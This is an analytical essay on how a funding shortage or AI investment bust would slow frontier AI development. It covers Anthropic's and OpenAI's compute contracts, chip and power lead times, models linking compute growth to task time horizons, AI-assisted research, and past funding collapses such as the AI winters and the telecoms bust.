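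In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know whether revenue in 2026 would be $20 billion or $50 billion, but he already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027 (Sources, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*). Anthropic booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would pass $50 billion for the year at October's pace.

Amodei gave a more extreme example in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, the company could in theory justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). He preferred to risk having too little compute.

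Anthropic's CEO had also suggested that some other AI companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments then grew nearly fivefold in six months, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its annualised revenue grew about as fast, so the company was cautious only in not betting on even faster growth.

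OpenAI's leaders have had the same worry. On 27 April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sarah Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough (summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*). Board members also questioned Altman's efforts to get more compute while growth was slowing, according to Quartz (2026). Altman and Friar replied that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. OpenAI's annualised revenue then roughly doubled by September, which eased the problem, but the stall in October and November brings it back.

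Companies can pass some of this risk on to their customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out another risk, that the capacity may arrive late. The contracts don't help in that case, because the company loses sales when it can't serve the demand it correctly predicted.

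### Why compute can't grow as fast as money

Even developers with plenty of money have to wait for compute. In an essay on lead times (the time between planning a project and using it), Epoch AI estimates how long that wait is at each scale of investment.

| Size of a developer's compute investment | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
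| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The essay argues that these waits slow growth even when investors have plenty of money. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to increase it perhaps tenfold and see what the new models earn before deciding on the next step. If every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, each step takes longer than the last. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

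This slowdown has not shown up so far in compute spending, which is still growing at least threefold a year at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors have also been willing to fund the next step before seeing returns on the last one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of which lenders arranged before the company's revenue surged. It concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but investors turned against AI spending two months later. According to the essay on lead times, the effect could be half as large as its estimate. Lead times can also be short, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

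Waits for power plants and grid connections are harder to shorten. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits and lawsuits could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

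Most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites Anthropic's warning that factories elsewhere may not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies need years to build new factories.

Local opposition could stop projects that have both money and chips. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need, partly to keep that cost off other customers' bills. Some investors cited political backlash against data centres as one reason they wanted a lower price for Anthropic's shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Their concern is little evidence of how many projects opponents have blocked.

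### Where unwanted capacity goes

While compute is scarce, one buyer's shortage of money has little effect on the total in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and buyers want 130. If one buyer cuts its demand by 20, total demand is still 110, so all 100 units stay in use. Total use falls only if demand drops by more than 30.

Some contracts already provide for a company with more money than the original customer to take over computing capacity. If Anthropic stops paying for the Google-designed chips it leases through a company that Broadcom supports, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. At the Lake Mariner data centre, Google can similarly pay the missed rent and become the tenant. Meta has agreed to buy any chips that the neocloud Nebius fails to sell to others, according to The Information.

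A company that takes over chips another company used for experiments may not do frontier research with them, and could use them to run its advertising system instead. If demand falls short of expectations everywhere at once, there will be no buyer for the chips.

A shortage can also become a surplus while demand is still growing fast. For example, buyers might want 130 units of capacity when 100 exist. If demand doubles each year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, they would want 260 units after one year, when 250 exist, and 520 after two years, when 625 exist.

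### What a company would cut first

A company that has promised a minimum payment saves nothing by leaving chips idle. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic's contract with Amazon has such a clause. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of the $110 billion it has agreed to buy by April 2036, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion, so it would do better to give the spare chips to its researchers.

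Anthropic would therefore start with the compute it can cancel. It could stop renting at short notice, then cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI. Cancelling that agreement would save about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. SpaceXAI could also cancel, to give the chips to a higher-paying customer, so Anthropic might lose them even if it weren't short of money.

The next decision is how to divide the remaining compute. Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's prospectus to estimate how the company splits its compute spending.

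| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers came with almost seven dollars of revenue. Research brings in nothing until it leads to a better model, so a company that urgently needs cash has a strong reason to take chips from research. Research also uses a much larger share of computing than serving customers does, and a team can stop an experiment within days.

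OpenAI's split was similar in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research compute went into experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

A modest fall in total compute could therefore cause a large fall in experiments. Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers, 10 for its next big training run and 60 for experiments. If it loses 20 units and takes them all from experiments, total compute falls by a fifth but compute for experiments falls by a third. Its next model still comes out on time, but later models are worse because the company has tested fewer ideas for them.

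A company might protect its research if it expects to lose customers without a better model. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. OpenAI could limit free use of ChatGPT before cutting research, since more than nine in ten of its weekly users don't pay. That would save compute quickly but leave fewer people who might later subscribe or see advertisements.

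### Whether a bust would help research

Some people expect a bust to help research by making compute cheaper. If customers disappeared, data centre owners would still do better renting out their chips at any price above running costs than leaving them idle. If running costs are 40% of the normal rent and a surplus pushes rents down to that level, a researcher whose budget has halved can buy 25% more compute than before. Researchers might also be freer to try designs other than today's language models if they were under less pressure to ship products.

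The cheap compute would go mainly to buyers who hadn't already committed their money. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to long contracts at shortage prices, so lower rents would help them much less than they would help a university or a start-up. The two companies might also face new competitors with lower costs.

The opposing prediction is that a bust would end the growth in compute that progress has depended on. A surplus increases research compute only once. If research compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling it equals about nine months of growth, and tripling it equals about 14 months. A tripling is possible in principle, because the leading independent developers used less than a third of the world's AI compute in 2025. After that, research compute would stay roughly flat until companies started building again, and old chips would gradually drop out of use.

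How quickly growth could resume depends on what companies stopped building. Data-centre buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so finished but half-empty sites would let developers skip some of the longest waits. If a manufacturer had cancelled a chip factory during the bust, developers would wait longer, because a replacement would take four or five years. The cheap-compute argument therefore seems most convincing for the first year or two, after which the loss of new construction would matter more.

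Existing revenue would still pay for a lot of computing. *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a forum exchange, estimates that a gigawatt of AI compute costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract. One reply suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach about $100 billion in revenue with capabilities close to those already available, which would be enough for about five gigawatts each. If the trend at the time had continued, a single training system would have used five gigawatts by 2028.

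Anthropic is already close to the revenue in that example. If it spent 60% of its $81 billion of annualised revenue on compute, it could pay for three to five gigawatts. With the same share of its own annualised revenue, OpenAI could pay for two or three gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 it used in 2025. Without new investors, both companies could keep working at roughly their recent scale if customers stayed and the companies could get out of contracts for more compute, but they could not keep multiplying their compute each year.

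### Which developers could keep going

Google's AI researchers work inside Alphabet, whose operations brought in about $127 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet could stop expanding its data centres and still pay for a very large research programme. Meta also has a profitable advertising business, but it has no public cloud business to rent out spare chips. A rich parent company can still choose to cut research that it could afford to continue, and shareholders who dislike the spending can press it to do so.

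OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on their own revenue, reserves and investors. Anthropic looks safer since its share sale, while OpenAI has found investors harder to persuade. OpenAI also has less room for a revenue shortfall, because its plans assume that revenue will more than double in 2027.

City AM predicted in the spring that Microsoft, Amazon or Google would probably absorb OpenAI if its revenue fell short. A takeover would do less harm to research than a disorderly bankruptcy, because staff and chips could stay together. A buyer that already supplied OpenAI with computing would owe part of the compute bill to itself. But a buyer with its own frontier models might combine the two research programmes and spend less on them than the two companies had spent separately.

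Anthropic would be harder to take over. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of shareholders' votes on general matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. The founders could refuse an offer that other shareholders wanted to accept, though they would have less choice if Anthropic couldn't pay its bills.

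Governments might also provide funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American developers would seek more defence work after a bust. The Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, each worth at most $200 million. Anthropic alone spent almost $9 billion on compute in six months. Defence work would have to grow enormously to replace private investment, and developers might have to shift their research towards military uses to win the contracts.

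Chatham House thinks Chinese developers would cope better because they combine private money with state investment and subsidies, and have concentrated on smaller, cheaper models. If American companies raised prices or served only their richest customers, Chinese companies could sell to everyone else. The analysis rests partly on a claim that language models were reaching a plateau. The capability indices of 2026 don't support that claim, but the argument about funding doesn't depend on it.

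A bust could bring Chinese developers a lot of customers, but they would find it harder to take the technical lead. Surplus chips in American data centres would not automatically become available to them, and Chatham House suggests that Washington might respond by tightening its controls on chip exports. Chinese developers might therefore not get the compute to train larger models than their American rivals.

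## How much slower capabilities would grow with less computing power

How much a shortage of chips would slow AI depends on how researchers find better algorithms. If they do it mainly by running experiments, a shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs. If they do it mainly by thinking, and AI systems can do more of that thinking each year, capabilities could keep rising quickly with about the same computing power. The limited evidence available suggests that experiments matter more.

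### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if experiments do nearly all the work. Their model has two equations. One turns training into capability:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling compute therefore has the same effect on the time horizon as doubling algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function.

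The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how much harder improvements get once researchers have found the easy ones.

Writing g for a growth rate, the main result takes four steps:

1. The first equation implies g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%.
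2. Dividing the second equation by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, g_A settles at the level where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which is g_A = (λ/β)·g_E.
3. Together these give g_Y = γ(g_C + (λ/β)·g_E).
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at its rate, g, so g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g.

Between 2019 and 2025 METR's time horizons grew at a roughly steady rate, and so did OpenAI's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of research compute, and halving one halves the other. (Halving a growth rate means going from fourfold a year to twofold, since two years of doubling equal one year of quadrupling.)

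They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI from an earlier study. With these values, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same. Ten times the research compute lengthens it 7.7-fold once researchers have had time to find the better algorithms that the extra experiments make possible. On a logarithmic scale, about half of compute's effect therefore comes through better algorithms.

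### How long the delay would be

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, counts a working month as 167 hours and compares a task of that length to a new employee's first project. To reach 167 hours from 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements, the time horizon would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)).

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Time to one-month tasks, compute growth unchanged | Time to one-month tasks, compute growth halved |
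|---|---|---|
| 4 months (pace since 2024) | 14 months | 27 months |
| 7 months (pace since 2019) | 24 months | 47 months |

The table assumes that the slowdown starts at once, but developers have already ordered much of next year's compute. If compute growth halves a year from now instead, the delay at the four-month pace is less than two months, because three of the 3.4 doublings will already have happened.

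Whitfill and colleagues made a longer forecast from OpenAI's plans. They reconstructed the company's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They then projected it to 2030 using the spending plan The Information reported in September 2025, assuming chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Under that plan, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

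In this projection, AI systems can then do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because the tasks AI systems can do at that reliability are always shorter, so they have further to go when the slowdown begins. For the same reason, a slowdown hardly delays tasks that AI systems can nearly do already, but it delays very long ones a lot.

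### How well the model fits

The model predicts that, for AI systems trained with the same algorithms, a graph of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute is a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly at all in method. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

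They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little data for the largest model. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with Hoffmann's formula, the R² rose to 0.949.

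The formulas for pre-training loss implied that doubling the length of task a model can finish takes 49 to 90 times the training compute, but with γ at 0.45 it takes less than five times. Errors on real tasks therefore seem to fall much faster than the loss does, at least in these two families.

The data cover only two families, so the remaining bend could be real and the straight-line forecast could be too optimistic. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. It raises the forecast delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven, because each further doubling takes more compute than the last.

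OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since then. If it can pay for what it projected in July 2026, before its revenue stalled, it will have more compute in 2030 than the forecast assumes, and the delays will be shorter. But the forecast extends the growth rate of the plan's last year indefinitely, so a plan that brings spending forward could also lead to slower growth after 2030.

The model also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff whose number grew 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They point out that a company short of money would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

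The years since 2024 are harder to explain with the model. Horizons went from doubling every seven months to about every four, so their exponential growth rate rose about 1.75-fold. If the model is right, the exponential growth rate of research compute must have risen by the same factor, from fourfold a year to about elevenfold.

There is little sign of such a jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects public estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But hardly anyone outside the companies knows how much compute went into models released after 2024, so these figures can't rule out a recent acceleration.

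Anthropic's research compute is growing at fairly close to the rate the model requires, but OpenAI's is not. Allowing for cheaper chips, OpenAI's research budget bought about 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, slower growth than before. Anthropic's research budget bought roughly seven times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

The most likely explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. This weakens the forecast more than it weakens the proportional rule behind it, because the rule is still a reasonable guide when no such new method appears.

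### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

Whitfill and colleagues tie algorithmic progress to experiments, but it may also depend on the size of training runs. When researchers measure algorithmic progress, they usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On that assumption, an earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

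Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that gain came from. They removed later improvements, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding word order, from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch to transformers, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

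Next they trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two trend lines to the scale of 2023 training runs implies a 352-fold advantage for the transformer. Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and data adds a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, but almost nothing for small models.

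Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run (10^16 FLOP), the same eleven years of discoveries produced only about a 20-fold gain.

If recent discoveries work the same way, a developer whose training runs stop growing loses much of the benefit of new algorithms as well as the benefit of extra compute. The developer may also miss the best algorithms, since a method that helps only in large runs looks ordinary in a small experiment.

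The experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from these experiments to runs about a million times larger than the small run above. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as transformers. The study covers pre-training methods up to 2023, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models.

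Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, but they suggest this may be because researchers knew larger runs were coming and found algorithms that suited them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, as some university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but it would take time, and nobody knows how many such methods there are.

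### Fewer chips or slower growth

Cutting the amount of compute has a very different effect from cutting its growth rate. Suppose a company's research compute drops to a tenth overnight and then grows fourfold a year, as it did before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons eventually grow at their old rate again but stay about 20 months behind their previous path, because that is how long compute takes to grow back tenfold.

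If the company loses no chips but compute growth halves, horizons fall six months further behind every year. The lag passes 20 months after about three years and four months, and it keeps growing. A lasting fall in growth therefore eventually causes a longer delay than a large but temporary loss of chips.

If compute stops growing, then under the proportional rule horizons eventually stop growing too, but only after a long time. This example sets β to 1 for simplicity and assumes that algorithms were becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year before compute stopped growing. With the number of experiments fixed, efficiency then rises by a constant amount each year, reaching 2.3 times its starting level after one year and six times after four. On the old trend, it would have reached 150 times its starting level after four years. The time horizon lengthens about 2.3-fold over those four years,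 compared with more than a hundredfold at the seven-month doubling time.

An analysis from July 2026 looks at the harshest combination, in which a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute and gets no growth afterwards. It treats a company's training as a single run that never ends. In the notation used above, with M for the effective training that the best model has accumulated and T for the compute spent on training each year:

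dM/dt = A · T

(dA/dt) / A = R / A^β

Research effort (R) comes mostly from experiments. The rate of progress is the growth rate of M, which equals A·T/M, where A is the level of algorithms and T is computing power. If computing power falls to a tenth of its previous level, the rate of progress at first falls to a tenth as well. It then partly recovers as algorithms improve, and settles at the rate at which algorithms are improving.

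If the cut makes research effort m times smaller, the equations give:

slowdown = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times the compute for experiments makes AI research about 2.5 times as productive, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for m. With β at 1, progress is then five times slower, because research is 2.5 times less productive and the company needs algorithms twice as efficient to reach any given capability with its smaller training runs. The slowdown is only 2.5-fold if improvements barely get harder to find (β near zero), and it approaches tenfold if they get harder very fast.

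In simulations with the AI Futures Model, which forecasters use to estimate when AI will automate research, capabilities grow about six times more slowly at a company with reduced compute than at one whose compute is frozen at its full level (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). The gap would be wider if the second company's compute kept growing.

The estimate treats training as one endless run. Cutting accumulated training tenfold instead would exaggerate the slowdown, because it would imply that the company had lost its existing models. Applying each new algorithm to all past training would understate the slowdown, because old work would improve without using any more computing power. An endless run leaves out the times when developers have to start again from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the chips, so the real slowdown could be worse than sixfold. Most of the uncertainty in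 the estimate comes from disagreement over how fast algorithms are improving now.

A funding shortage is unlikely to cut a developer's compute by 90% while its contracts still run. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a company that lost half its research compute would progress about 1.7 times more slowly than one whose research compute stayed the same.

The delay also depends on when compute growth stops. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping it at the start of 2027 delayed the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed automation only until early 2031, because by then the company already had most of the compute it needed.

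### AI systems as researchers

AI that does research is the main thing that could make up for lost compute. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

The version of the horizon model that includes staff gives an idea of how much this could help:

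g_Y = γ[(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α))·g + (λ/β)·α·g_L]

Of the new terms, α is labour's weight in research, which Whitfill and colleagues take to be 0.67 at OpenAI, and g_L is the growth rate of research labour. Labour in the table includes AI systems. The table compares each case with the pace when compute grows fourfold a year and labour grows 1.6-fold.

| Yearly growth in research labour, human and AI | Horizon growth if compute doubles each year | Horizon growth if compute stops growing |
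|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 57% of the normal pace | 14% |
| 3-fold | 76% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 112% | 69% |

If AI effectively made the research workforce ten times larger every year, that would more than make up for halving the growth in computing power, but it would not fully make up for stopping that growth completely.

The table treats labour growth as independent of compute, so it understates the slowdown from having less compute. AI labour grows because models get better and because companies have the chips to run more copies, and both need compute.

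If AI agents did the research, a shortage of chips would probably limit the testing of ideas more than the number of agents a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI agents use about 500,000 on a job that takes a researcher one day. If the agents were as good as human experts and needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company of that size that lost nine-tenths of its chips could still run about two million, but it would have far fewer chips left for testing their ideas.

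The table also assumes that extra labour can replace missing experiments fairly well. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if compute and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute.

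The elasticity of substitution measures how easily companies can replace compute with researchers. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. Whitfill and Wu first measured compute in FLOP and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. They then measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. Each such experiment takes more compute as the best models grow. On this measure the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

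The data can't show which of these is right, because there are only 27 observations and the second result depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI estimates a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when only about a tenth of its research and development compute went to final training runs.

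Even the pessimistic result is less bad than it sounds for a company short of money. If training runs stop growing, experiments at the scale of those runs stop getting more expensive. A company that cut the computing power for training runs and for experiments by the same proportion could run as many experiments as before, but on smaller models, so it would learn less about what works in large ones.

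### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI sped up research enough, each improvement would lead to a larger one and progress would accelerate without any more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close developers are to that point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some proportion x.
2. A 1% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. This is a rough inference from estimates that both have been tripling each year.
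3. Each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so a proportional gain of x adds about 6.5x points.

One point therefore leads to 6.5x further points. The loop sustains itself if 6.5x is more than one, which means x must exceed about 15%.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

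At 9%, one point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35 of another, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.5 points. Below the threshold, AI research therefore amplifies growth from outside the loop, including growth in compute, and it amplifies a shortfall in the same way. If all the outside inputs grow half as fast, progress is still about half as fast, though from a higher starting rate.

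The threshold is uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort has still only been tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a true figure of 9% would already exceed it. They also expect x to rise as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds this worthwhile, but those chips are no longer available for experiments.

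A METR experiment suggests that running more AI is a poor substitute for the other inputs at present. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but nearly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

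The most optimistic calculation concerns a later stage, when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β with labour as the input, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Central estimates of r from past data in three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else held it back. A funding shortage would then hardly matter to a company that had automated its research.

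However, two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs and more experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly, as it would be in a funding shortage.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might become extremely good at making training more efficient, a task where a program can measure the result, but improve much more slowly at the work most customers want done. A developer could then make rapid progress in its own research and still not earn enough to buy more chips.

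## What earlier funding collapses did to technical progress

No frontier AI developer has been through a long funding shortage, so estimates of its effects have to rely on modelling. But AI research lost funding in the late 1980s, and perhaps in the 1970s, and investors abandoned British railways in the 1840s and telecoms networks in 2000. After these collapses, technical progress usually continued, but often more slowly or in areas that had received little of the funding.

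### The doubtful AI winter of the 1970s

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories date the first one from 1974 to 1980 and attribute it to the Lighthill report of 1973, which the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

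Poor results don't fully explain the cuts. AI researchers had promised too much. In 1960 Herb Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. But funders and politicians also had other motives. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Britain's Science Research Council wanted the Lighthill report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research. In 1973 it barred the Advanced Research Projects Agency, AI's main sponsor, from funding work without a direct military use.

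Haigh thinks it is unclear whether the report led to a wide fall in funding. Membership of the main American professional group for AI nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than technical progress, and the few elite laboratories that had lived on military money may well have struggled. Still, with membership growing this much, we can't learn much from the period about the effects of a funding collapse.

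Machine translation is a clearer case. American funding largely ended after a scientific panel's damning report in 1966. In the late 1980s, IBM got impressive results using statistical methods it had developed for speech recognition.

### The collapse of expert systems

AI funding did collapse in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written down from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold expert-system software and expensive workstations built to run Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. The US government also invested, partly from fear of Japanese competition. In 1983 its military research agency, by then called DARPA, began a programme whose goals included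 self-driving vehicles.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a collapse that mostly followed disappointing results. Companies that had bought expert systems to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few other companies could afford. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. General budget cuts also played a part, and makers of Lisp machines lost customers to cheaper general-purpose computers.

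A comparison with relational databases supports this explanation. They reached the market at about the same time, also through start-ups with close ties to universities and despite similar doubts that they were practical, but database companies such as Oracle thrived. A general shortage of money would probably have hurt them too.

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's column *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for students and young researchers. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, likewise finds that AI busts affect research funding as well as commercial investment.

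Yet several technologies that people now call AI improved a lot during those years. In 1984 IBM could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could transcribe continuous speech. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers, the basis of today's models, and ten years later commercial machines were using such networks to read cheques.

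IBM paid for the speech work because it wanted a new market for its mainframes, and Bell Labs developed the cheque reader. Neither company depended on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Haigh adds that the loss of faith in hand-written rules made room for other ideas. So the winter ended the growth of expert systems but did much less harm to the methods that eventually replaced them.

Even so, progress in neural networks was slow. They stayed marginal until the 2010s, and their breakthrough, AlexNet's victory in an image-recognition contest, came in 2012, 26 years after the 1986 paper. More grants might have shortened the wait, but perhaps not by much, because neural networks also needed a lot of data and computing power, which were still scarce in the 1990s.

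### Telecoms after 2000

The telecoms bust is the closest of these cases to a sudden halt in private infrastructure spending. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom to 1997, when new technology and new regulation made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Total investment is commonly put at about $500 billion. Laying the fibre-optic cable cost only about $30 billion, according to NYU Stern.

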